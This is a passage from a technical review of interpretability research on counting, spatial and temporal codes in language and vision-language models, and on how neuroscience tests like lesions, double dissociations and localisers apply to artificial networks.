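Researchers have looked for the same code in models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families on 1,000 documents wrapped to 150 characters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range across sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
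| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has almost four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more. In the stronger models, the average activations again formed a smooth curve, and some of the sparse-autoencoder features that T-Tech examined in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B had bumps.

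T-Tech used only one text width, 150. At a fixed width, the distance from the left edge determines the distance to the margin almost exactly, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In three of the models, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters. Testing other widths would show whether the length of a turn depends on the width.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added causal tests in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a helix in which two directions rotated with the count and a third rose almost steadily. A linear probe can recover the count from the third direction without detecting the rotation. Removing all three directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, but removing three random directions had almost no effect.

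The helix only partly explains how well the model does. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to make its helix more regular, without training it on where lines should break. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes the training made.

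*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a smooth spiral in layers 18 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B, but the count subspace had more effect on line breaks in layers 0 to 5, where the averages were bunched together at one end. Choosing the layer with the clearest curve would therefore have missed the layers with the strongest causal effect.

The same mechanism appears in tasks without lines. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads compared the current position in the sentence with the target length, and their combined output grew as the end approached. The same heads were involved when the model predicted the end of a random string of characters after two earlier strings of equal length. Replacing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings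 with those from shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end for the third string.

In the random strings, the codes for current position and target length lay on curves that matched where position equaled length, much as the codes for column and line width do in Haiku's boundary heads. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so the confirmation isn't fully independent, but the model and tasks are different.

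These results make it harder to call the mechanism a location code, because counting words in a sentence is closer to counting steps than to finding a place on a page. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that the model represented target lengths in words, DNA sequences and random characters in similar ways, with a roughly constant conversion rate between them. This may be because the heads measure every length in tokens. Random strings have a fairly steady number of characters per token, so a token count would also give a constant rate. Testing strings of equal length that split into very different numbers of tokens would show which unit the heads use.

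## Vision-language models: codes for where an object is and when it appears

A model that answers questions about videos has to track where an object is in the frame and when it appears, and the two can vary independently. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found vectors for both in the activation of the word that names the object. Adding either kind of vector changed the model's answers. But nobody seems to have tested whether the location vectors also change answers about time, or whether the time vectors also change answers about location.

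In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns patches of an image into tokens, and a language model processes them before the text of the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the language model then adds a vector for an object's location to the activation of the object's name. Given "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the model would add one vector to "dog" and another to "cat", and later layers would compare the two words without using the image again.

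### Swapping activations between mirror images

To find out where the models hold location, Kang and colleagues ran them on photographs and on mirrored copies, with the same question. At one layer, they replaced some of the activations from the original run with those from the mirrored run. They measured the effect as

$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

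where each $P$ is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A shift of 1 means that the swap changed the answer as much as mirroring the whole photograph.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded in later ones. The effect of swapping all the text tokens was weak in early layers and grew in later ones. Swapping only the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, which is consistent with location passing from the image to the object words and then to the rest of the text.

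As a control, Kang and colleagues recoloured the photographs instead of mirroring them. The shifts then ranged from about −20 to 20, which they treat as noise. But recolouring barely affects a left-right answer, so the denominator of the shift is close to zero. For example, if recolouring lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.89 and a swap lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70, the shift is 0.20/0.01 = 20. The control would be easier to interpret if they reported changes in probability instead.

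### Extracting a vector for each location

Kang and colleagues made synthetic images with objects placed on a 4×4 grid. Let $\phi(o,p)$ be the activation of the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $p$. With $N$ objects and an $m \times m$ grid, the location vector for cell $p$ is

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\Big[\phi(o,p) - \bar\phi(o)\Big], \qquad \bar\phi(o) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{p}\phi(o,p)$$

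Subtracting each object's mean removes what the word's activation has in common across all locations. Averaging over objects then keeps the effect of location that the objects share. For example, take a 2×2 grid, two objects and a network with two units:

| Cell | "dog" | "cup" | "dog" minus its mean | "cup" minus its mean | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (5, 1) | (1, 6) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1) |
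| Top right | (9, 1) | (3, 6) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.5, −1) |
| Bottom left | (5, 3) | (1, 8) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Bottom right | (9, 3) | (3, 8) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

The mean is (7, 2) for "dog" and (2, 7) for "cup". Moving from left to right changes $\Delta$ by (3, 0), and moving from top to bottom changes it by (0, 2).

Song and Zhong applied the same decomposition to GPT-2, using sequence indices instead of grid cells and texts instead of objects. It has the same weakness here. If moving right had lowered the first unit by 4 for "cup", the horizontal part of $\Delta$ would have been zero, even though both words would still carry the location.

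In the real models, the vectors formed an approximate grid when projected onto their horizontal and vertical directions. In some models these two directions were highly correlated, so those models may partly confuse horizontal with vertical location.

### Steering answers about location

Kang and colleagues added the vector for a cell on the right to the model's activations at the object's word and subtracted the vector for the mirrored cell on the left, to move the object's represented position from left to right. They tested this in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, on questions about real photographs, always pushing toward the opposite of the model's original answer. The median share of left-right answers that flipped was about 64% (the paper gives both 64.4% and 64.6%), compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length.

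Because there are only two possible answers, a push that merely erased the location and left the model answering at random would produce a flip rate of about 50%. The comparison with noise favours the location vectors, because the team chose the three layers where those vectors had the most effect and used the same layers for the noise.

The pushes were also very large. The team scaled each vector to five times the length of the activation it modified. They wrote that subtracting the opposite vector keeps the activation's overall length about the same, but vectors for opposite sides tend to point in opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other usually makes the push longer. In the 2×2 example, the combined push would be about eight times as long as the activation. The mean substitution in Claude 3.5 Haiku was gentler because it replaced one typical value with another.

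Two further results make it unlikely that the location vectors only disrupt the model. On 100 photographs, vectors for cells on the right made "right" more likely and vectors for cells on the left made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. When the team gave LLaVA, one of the weaker models, the correct location vectors at an early layer, its accuracy on synthetic images rose by 13.4%.

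The words "left" and "right" in the question also carry this information. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, adding the vectors to these words flipped 48% of answers, compared with 72% when the vectors were added to the object words.

### Vectors for time

Kang and colleagues repeated the extraction in three video models, LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They made synthetic eight-frame videos, varying when each object appeared but always keeping it in the centre of the image. In the formula, they replaced the grid cell with the frame number. Because location never changed, the resulting vectors can't be location vectors.

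The vectors might still track how recently the object appeared rather than its frame number, since later frames have fewer tokens between them and the question. Adding blank frames after the object disappears could distinguish these possibilities, because it would make the object less recent without changing its frame number. In all three models, the vectors for the last frame or frames also lay far from the rest. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because many training questions depend only on how a video ends.

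Kang and colleagues also tested the vectors causally on real videos in LLaVA-Video. Adding a vector for a late frame made the answer "after" more likely, and adding one for an early frame made "before" more likely. Swapping activations between a video and its reversed copy gave a noisier version of the earlier result, and the object words again mattered most in the middle layers. The paper does not report how often the time vectors flip the answer compared with noise, so it is hard to compare their strength with that of the location vectors.

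### The missing cross-steering test

Kang and colleagues checked whether different vectors interfere with each other within an image. In LLaVA, horizontal steering didn't affect answers about "above" and "below", and vertical steering didn't affect answers about "left" and "right". But steering an object's height changed answers about whether it was in front of or behind another object, so the model doesn't represent height and depth separately.

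For location and time, they looked only at geometry. They extracted vectors from LLaVA-Video for objects in one of three locations and one of eight frames, and found that the spatial and temporal directions were well separated. The directions in which the network writes two variables can be at right angles even if the network reads them together. Suppose that the location vector is $a = (1, 0)$ and the time vector is $b = (0, 1)$, and that later layers compute

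$$\text{where} = h_1, \qquad \text{when} = h_2 + 0.5\,h_1$$

from the activation $h$. Adding $a$ changes the "where" answer by 1 and the "when" answer by 0.5. A model that worked like this would tend to judge objects on the right as later than they were.

The way to find out is to steer each vector and measure both answers:

| | Answer to "where?" | Answer to "when?" |
|---|---|---|
| Steer location | Should change | Should stay the same |
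| Steer time | Should stay the same | Should change |

The videos should contain two stationary objects and include every combination of left or right with early or late. Before any steering, the model would have to answer questions about both position and time accurately. The experimenter should use the weakest steering that reliably changes the intended answer, and should record changes in log-odds, because counting only changed answers would miss a small effect on the other answer.

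An off-diagonal effect could be leakage or disruption, and reversing the steering direction helps to tell them apart. If steering right makes "later" more likely and steering left makes "earlier" more likely, the location vector is leaking into the model's answer about time. If both directions favour the same answer, or just make the model less certain, the steering is probably disrupting the model.

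*Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the bottom row of the table. For each video, they subtracted the final token's activation on the reversed video from its activation on the original. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pushing later layers' activations against this vector lowered accuracy by 27.4 points on questions about the order of events and by 36.3 points on questions about how an object changed. Accuracy fell by less than one point on questions about actions and speed, whose answers stay the same when a video runs backwards.

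This still falls short of the full test. None of these categories includes questions about where a stationary object is. The vector was also much shorter for the questions about actions and speed, and the team didn't rescale it, so the intervention was weaker on those questions. The vector isn't purely a time vector either, because reversing a video of a ball rolling left also changes where the ball ends up.

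### Encodings with separate axes for time and space

Some models have a form of separation built in. GPT-2 and similar language models number tokens along one dimension, but Qwen's vision models number image tokens by time, height and width. All patches in a frame share a time number, and each patch's height and width numbers are its row and column. The models use these numbers for rotary encoding, which reserves a different part of each query and key for each axis. *GIRAFFE* (2024) gives the split in the original scheme as 2:3:3 for time, height and width.

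With one pair of arrows per axis, the attention score between two tokens is

$$A_t\cos(\theta_t\,\Delta t + \phi_t) + A_h\cos(\theta_h\,\Delta h + \phi_h) + A_w\cos(\theta_w\,\Delta w + \phi_w)$$

where $\Delta t$, $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w$ are the distances between the tokens in time, rows and columns. The $\theta$s are the rotations per step, and the $A$s and $\phi$s depend on the tokens' content. Moving a patch two columns to the right changes only the last term.

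The activations may not preserve this separation. The three terms add up to a single score, so a patch two columns away can get the same score as one two frames away. Like other rotary encodings, this one adds nothing to the residual stream, so any separate codes there must be learned.

*Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) explains that a text token has the same number on the time, height and width axes, so the three aren't separate for text. A word that comes ten tokens later is ten steps further along each axis, just as steps and squares increase together in the corridor.

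### Whether the models use the separate axes

The language model's width axis seems to matter very little for left-right answers. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column numbers of the image patches without changing any pixels. When they did this inside the vision encoder, three models gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored image on 84–93% of left-right questions, compared with 6–20% without the edit. When they did it in the language model instead, at most 2.8% of answers changed, counting only questions that the model got right for both the original and the mirrored image.

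The language-model test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its width axis uses the slowest rotations and the edit turned each arrow by at most about a third of a degree. The test should be stronger for Qwen3-VL, which interleaves the axes so that each gets both fast and slow rotations. The edit changed only 2.0% of that model's answers. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) also concluded that position encoding matters much more in the vision encoder than in the language model.

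Location therefore seems to reach the language model mainly as part of the image tokens' content. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that a linear map from position encodings accounted for 85–90% of the variance in the location vectors of three models. That result alone is weak evidence, because any two codes that change smoothly across an image will be related. However, Cui and colleagues' edits show that the encoder's position code affects the model's answers.

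The language model's height and width axes do matter for drawing a box around an object. In *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all the patches in an image the same row and column numbers for attention between patches. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the box task fell from 86.1% to 5.3%, while the average score on general spatial questions fell only from 49.7 to 48.6. Doing the same for attention between text and patches made almost no difference to either score.

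But a model can learn to do without these axes. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version with the patch-to-patch differences removed from the start, it scored 85.9% on the box task, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary design. The gap was larger when the boxes had to be very precise, with the modified version scoring 23.9% and the ordinary design 28.0%.

The time axis has a similarly small role. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies more on the time numbers or on the order of the tokens. Reversing the time numbers while keeping the frames in order lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 points. Reversing the frames while keeping each frame's original time number lowered it by up to 15 points. The model therefore gets the order of events mostly from the causal mask. Blocking attention between frames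 hurt performance most around layer 10, and blocking the question's attention to the frames hurt it most around layer 15.

Information about time may also fade in later layers. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards. In video encoders aligned with language, the probes did well in early or middle layers but dropped towards chance in late ones. In Shin and colleagues' language models, the difference between a video and its reversed copy peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank. A small difference can still be readable, so the shrinkage doesn't prove that the models lose the information. But adding the earlier difference back into later layers raised average accuracy on one benchmark by 1 to 3 points in all three models tested, which suggests that the later layers make too little use of it.

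Some designers have moved part of the time signal out of the rotations. According to *RIG-RoPE* (2026), the developers of Qwen3.5-Omni reported that widely spaced time numbers can weaken the model's handling of long inputs, and they insert timestamps as text instead.

An experimenter could run the 2×2 test at the input, without oversized steering vectors, because location comes mainly from the encoder's position code and time mainly from frame order. Mirroring the encoder's columns should change the answers to "where?", and reversing the frames should change the answers to "when?". The questions should offer more than two options, because disruption can look like a reversal when there are only two. In Cui and colleagues' study, shifting the encoder's columns by half the image also flipped 78–84% of left-right answers, even though a shift isn't a mirror. In a test with the options "left",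 "right", "on" and "under", mirroring the rows changed about half of the left-right answers in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, but almost never to the opposite side. Cui and colleagues also mirrored the columns for videos, which flipped 96% of left-right answers, but each video consisted of four identical frames, so these videos couldn't test answers about time.

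## What neuroscience tests can and cannot show about an artificial network

Neuroscientists designed their usual tests for noisy recordings from a small sample of cells, in animals they could not copy or retrain from scratch. Some of their assumptions don't hold for artificial networks. Researchers can also run experiments on these networks that they can't run on a rat, such as mirroring the column numbers inside a vision encoder without changing any pixels in the image.

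### Cell types in networks that never navigate

The names "time cell" and "place cell" describe a cell's activity, but people often take them to describe its function. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cell types in networks that have no spatial function. These networks, such as VGG-16, recognise objects in photographs.

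An agent in a virtual laboratory took 6,936 pictures, facing 24 directions at each of the 289 points on a 17 × 17 grid. The networks processed each picture separately and received no information about movement. Luo and colleagues trained linear decoders on the pictures from 30% of the points. At the remaining points, the decoders estimated the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than chance. They did so even when a network's weights were random.

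Many units also met criteria for place cells, border cells (active near walls) or head-direction cells (active when the animal faces a certain way), and most met more than one. The researchers removed the units with the strongest place-cell properties and trained a new decoder on the rest. It performed almost as well as the first, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing random units had a similar effect. Removing the units that the decoder had weighted most heavily reduced performance more, but the remaining units still carried some location information.

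The evidence that such units are inevitable is stronger than the evidence that they are superfluous. What a camera sees depends on where it is, so a network that preserves most of the picture also preserves the location. If the agent had always walked the same route, many of the same units would have looked like time cells, because each step would have had its own view. However, the criteria were loose, since a place field could cover anything from 10 pixels to half of the area. The reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, whose comments eLife published with the paper, also note that several of these cell types persist in rodents in the dark, when these networks would have no visual information.

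Testing the claim that the units are superfluous requires a different experiment. A decoder retrained without the removed units shows that other units also carry information about location. But these networks name objects, and nothing in them uses location, so removing a location code can't impair navigation. As one reviewer suggested, the researchers would have to lesion the units in a network that navigates. Luo and colleagues reply that their networks are null models, which anyone who claims a special role for a cell type should have to beat. That standard is reasonable, and untrained recurrent agents provide a similar baseline for time cells.

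The same reviewer gives the best defence of the labels, which is that "place cell" reports an observation and makes no claim about what the cell is for. This defence works if the label comes with a list of what the experimenter varied. In the studies that O'Keefe and Krupic survey, experimenters recorded many responses to smells, tones and objects in only one place. When they tested several places, the response nearly always depended on the place. For one smell-matching task, the survey lists 73% time-in-place cells and 11% time-only cells.

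Even when a network unit is correctly labeled a grid cell, it may not have the function that grid cells have in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the evidence on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. In mice, a genetic change that disrupts grid cells but spares other spatial cells impairs path integration. But in two studies, recurrent networks trained to path-integrate could do so without their grid cells. Units with striped firing patterns seemed to perform the path integration.

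### What it means that a code emerged

Grid cells are also the main test case for a popular kind of argument, in which researchers train a network on a task, find a code that resembles one in the brain, and conclude that the brain uses the code because it has to do the same task. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that recurrent networks develop hexagonal grid cells if they learn to path-integrate and their activity can't be negative.

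Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate their location to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit that scored as grid-like. The format in which the network had to report its location mattered most. Grid-like units appeared when the designers subtracted a wide bump of activity from a narrow one, so that each target was a bump with a negative ring around it, but not when the targets were coordinates or simple bumps.

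A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the narrow bump has width $\sigma$, the wide one has width $2\sigma$, and both have the same volume. The strength of spatial frequency $k$ in the target is then proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and peaks at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, which corresponds to ripples about $6.5\sigma$ apart, or about 78 cm if $\sigma$ is 12 cm. The targets therefore favour a particular spacing before training starts. A simple bump has only the first term, which is largest at $k = 0$, so it favours no spacing. Consistent with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target set the spacing of the grid.

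Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells emerge robustly exactly when their theory predicts. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this theory is about the targets, not path integration, since autoencoders that receive no velocity signal can develop grid-like units from the same targets. They also found that grid-like units appeared and disappeared as the target width varied from 8 to 20 cm, whereas Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had tested only 11 to 13 cm. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) had already reported grid-like activity in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

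Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could use the right ones. They see a bigger problem in the fact that real place cells don't have the negative ring. But they also find a role for path integration. Networks trained only to encode location efficiently can produce hexagonal grids, but in two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the grids, as in the brain. This is good evidence because it compares models that differ in one requirement, rather than comparing one model with a brain.

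Dorrell and Whittington found that when there were more units than locations to tell apart, place cells were the best code under every objective they tried, with or without path integration. Finding place-like units in a large network is therefore weak evidence about what the training required. Similarly, the sequence of time cells in one state space model came from the model's starting values, not from learning to track time.

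Some researchers compare networks with brains more formally, by using a regression to predict recorded neurons from the network's units. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the accuracy of such predictions rises with the logarithm of the network's effective dimensionality,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th main direction. If four directions have equal variance, $D$ is 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, $D$ is about 1.06. A network with a higher $D$ gives the regression more patterns to combine, so it may predict the neurons better without computing anything in the same way. A good fit to time cells is weak evidence for a shared timing mechanism unless the comparison networks have a similar $D$.

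### Double dissociation without modules

If a lesion impairs timing and spares navigation, the two may still depend on the same units, because timing may just be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a damaged knee, which can stop someone from running but not from walking. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A much more than task B and another does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results. In the classic example, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Researchers have traditionally concluded from a double dissociation that the two tasks depend on separate components, or modules.

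Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. His network pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate components for concrete words like "bed" and abstract ones like "fact". According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the connections leaving the letter units mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to a set of connections on the meaning side mainly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either set could produce either impairment.

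Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten versions from different random weights, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Comparing one patient of each kind could have shown a double dissociation, even though both had damage to the same set of connections. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more.

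These double dissociations are weak because Malharin and colleagues counted even small differences between the two kinds of words. On average, damage to the letter connections produced only one pattern of effects. Picking out individual cases can therefore mislead, and the same could happen in tests of time and position.

Suppose a network has 100 units, and each contributes to both timing and navigation. Contributions to each ability average 1% per unit, with a standard deviation of 1%, and a unit's two contributions are unrelated. Removing ten random units reduces each ability by 10% on average. But across 100 such removals, the most lopsided will reduce one ability by about 15% and the other by about 5%. An experimenter who reported only those removals would seem to have found a timing centre and a navigation centre.

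The experimenter should fix the rule for choosing which units to lesion before measuring the behaviour, and compare the result with many random lesions of the same size. The rule should also produce the same pattern in networks trained from other starting weights.

Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that going from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on what the other explanations are. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that, as a general principle, double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence.

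For time and location, however, the claim being tested is often weaker than modularity. If removing each code reliably ruins only the ability that depends on it, the codes are causally dissociable, regardless of how the network came to be organised that way. Plaut's result undermines only the further claim that the network has a timing module and a navigation module.

### Localisers

Before studying a brain region, neuroscientists often find it with a localiser, a short task that contrasts two conditions. To find language areas, for example, they can compare a person's brain activity when reading sentences with their activity when reading strings of made-up words. An experimenter can do the same with a language model by recording every unit's activity on both kinds of text and ranking the units by the difference, and can then ablate the top 1%.

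A localiser for time could contrast late tokens with early ones, and a localiser for location could contrast tokens on the right side of a line with those on the left. The two sets of tokens would have to match on location in the first contrast and on time in the second. If the late tokens also tend to be farther right than the early ones, the localiser for time will pick out units that track position along the line.

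Selecting the top 1% of units always produces a set, even in a network with no specialised units, so the experimenter has to check the selected units on new data, as with the cells selected in the timed navigation game. Random units are also a weak control if the localiser favours units with large activations, since removing those disturbs the network more. A better control would be units whose activations vary about as much as those of the localised units but don't differ between the two conditions. The most informative test would be to ablate each localised set and measure performance on both a timing task and a location task.

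### Lesions and cell types in a microprocessor

It is hard to check whether a neuroscience test gives the right answer about a brain, because nobody knows that answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

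Researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. But because some were necessary for just one game, a researcher might wrongly conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

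The search for cell types was not much more successful. An algorithm sorted the chip's transistors into types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. The groups partly matched real roles, such as holding a stored value, but fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the choice of behaviour was part of the problem. If the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, the lesions would have been more informative. An agent's tasks should likewise differ in one demand at a time. For example, the agent could walk the same maze in two tasks, pressing a button after ten steps in one and on a certain square in the other. Both tasks would require walking and pressing, so a lesion that impaired only one task would be easier to interpret.

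A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Disabling a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas brains and many trained networks have a lot of redundancy. Methods that fail on the chip might work better on a system that spreads its codes over many units, which is a reason to test them on artificial networks with known codes.

### Units, shuffles and seeds

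A network can supply thousands of units and millions of time steps, so almost any comparison can reach statistical significance. But units in one network share their training, their inputs and many of their connections. If $n$ units come from the same network, and $\rho$ measures how much more alike they are than units from different networks, they are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

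independent observations. With 500 units and $\rho = 0.05$, this is about 19. Adding more units from the same network can never raise it above 20.

Shuffling the data with a circular shift tests whether a unit's activity aligns with time more closely than expected by chance. If it does, the alignment could still come from location or have existed before training, and the result may not hold for other networks. Experimenters can also run as many episodes as they like, so even a tiny dependence on time will eventually be statistically significant, which makes the effect size more useful than the p-value.

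If the claim is about a kind of network or a kind of training, the better unit of replication is the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues searched 1,086 runs with settings chosen to favour grid cells. One run did better than the standard grid-producing set-up, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds did not. Someone who had trained only the successful network could have measured every unit in it and still been wrong about what those settings usually produce.

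A simple analysis can calculate one number per network, such as how much more the time code changes between tasks than the location code does, and test whether these numbers are consistently above zero. If there were no real difference, five networks would all differ in the same direction 1 time in 16, and six would do so 1 time in 32. A test that uses only the direction therefore needs at least six networks to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if the effect appears in ten networks out of ten, it could still be absent in as many as 26% of such networks (at 95% confidence).

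Companies rarely train a large language model more than once, so testing networks trained from different seeds isn't always possible. It isn't always necessary either. Someone building a monitor for Claude 3.5 Haiku needs to know what a feature does in that model, not in others that Anthropic might have trained. For that question, the experimenter should sample many independent texts, because tokens from the same text are not independent of each other, just as units from the same network are not.

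### When a rotation makes pure units look mixed

Even with plenty of seeds, a test on individual units can give a misleading answer. Suppose that one network has a unit for time and a unit for location, $h_1 = t$ and $h_2 = x$. A second network has the same activity rotated by 45 degrees:

$$r_1 = \frac{t + x}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{x - t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both units of the second network respond equally strongly to time and position, so their tuning plots will look mixed. Time and position can still be recovered exactly, since $t = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $x = (r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Rotating the next layer's weights to match makes the two networks give the same output for every input.

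Lesions of single units make the difference look even bigger. In the first network, removing $h_2$ destroys the location code and leaves the time code intact. In the second, removing $r_2$ leaves both formulas with the value $(t + x)/2$, which degrades the time and location codes equally. This is one way that lesions of different kinds of unit could have equal effects, as they did in the recurrent agents, even if the network as a whole kept its codes separate.

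Subspace tests avoid the problem because they remove a direction instead of a unit. In the second network, time changes the activity along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting the activity along this direction leaves

$$r_1' = r_2' = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The formula for time now gives 0 and the formula for location still gives $x$, as if the experimenter had removed $h_1$ from the first network. A rotation doesn't change any lengths or angles, so it can't change the result of such a test.

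Stretching the activity in one direction changes the angles between codes, so an angle is meaningful only for a particular scaling of the activity, and the experimenter has to check which directions affect the next layer.

There is good reason to examine single units in some layers, because many networks set negative activity to zero. In the second network, $r_2$ is negative whenever $t$ is greater than $x$, so this step would set it to zero and leave only the sum of time and location. The rotated code is then no longer equivalent to the original, and it matters which units carry which information. Dorrell and Whittington make a similar point about brains: a linear decoder can read a rotated place code as easily as the original, but firing rates can't be negative, and theories of grid cells rely on a constraint of this kind to break the symmetry between such codes. A transformer's residual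 stream has no such constraint on individual units, so labels for single units mean less there.

### What only an artificial network allows

Researchers can record every unit in a network, so they can test whether a code is absent, which neuroscientists can barely do in a brain. If a time decoder fails on a sample of 457 neurons, the time code may be in cells that the electrodes missed. If it fails at every layer of a network while the agent stays on one square, the network doesn't hold the time in a form that this kind of decoder can read. But a complete recording still has to be interpreted, even when the connections are known. Jonas and Kording had a full map of the connections in a simulated microprocessor and the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second.

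An experimenter can also change one part of a network's activity and leave the rest the same. Suppose an agent has been waiting for 30 steps. The experimenter saves its activity, makes two copies, and sets the time code in one copy to its usual value at step 20. Both copies then continue with the same inputs and random numbers. If the altered copy acts ten steps late but still takes the right route, the time code affects timing and not navigation. A lesion experiment cannot compare the damaged brain with an intact copy, and other brain regions may take over from the damaged one.

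To find out how a reward rule like those in the treadmill experiments shapes a code, an experimenter can train two agents from the same starting weights, one rewarded after a fixed number of steps and the other after a fixed number of squares. Any difference in their codes must come from the rule or from how training amplified its effects. Because small differences early in training can grow, the experimenter should repeat the comparison with many pairs.

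An experimenter can also plant the right answer, as Jonas and Kording recommend when they argue for testing methods on systems that people already understand. For time and location, the test set could include these networks:

- one with a step counter and a location code in separate units
- the same network with its activity rotated
- one in which every unit follows the same mixture of time and location
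- one that tracks only progress towards the goal.

A colleague could run the whole analysis without knowing which networks have separate codes for time and position. Suppose the analysis gives a positive result for 90% of the networks that have separate codes and 30% of those that don't. A positive result is then three times as likely if the codes are separate, so someone who started at even odds should raise their probability of separate codes to 75%. If the figures were 90% and 80%, the same result should raise it only to 53%.

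Hand-built codes are usually tidier than learned ones, so these figures will probably overstate how well the test works on learned codes. Adding noise, irrelevant variables and correlated routes would make the trial more realistic. If the test still can't distinguish a step counter from a location code when the experimenter has built both into the network, it isn't worth running on a network whose codes are unknown.
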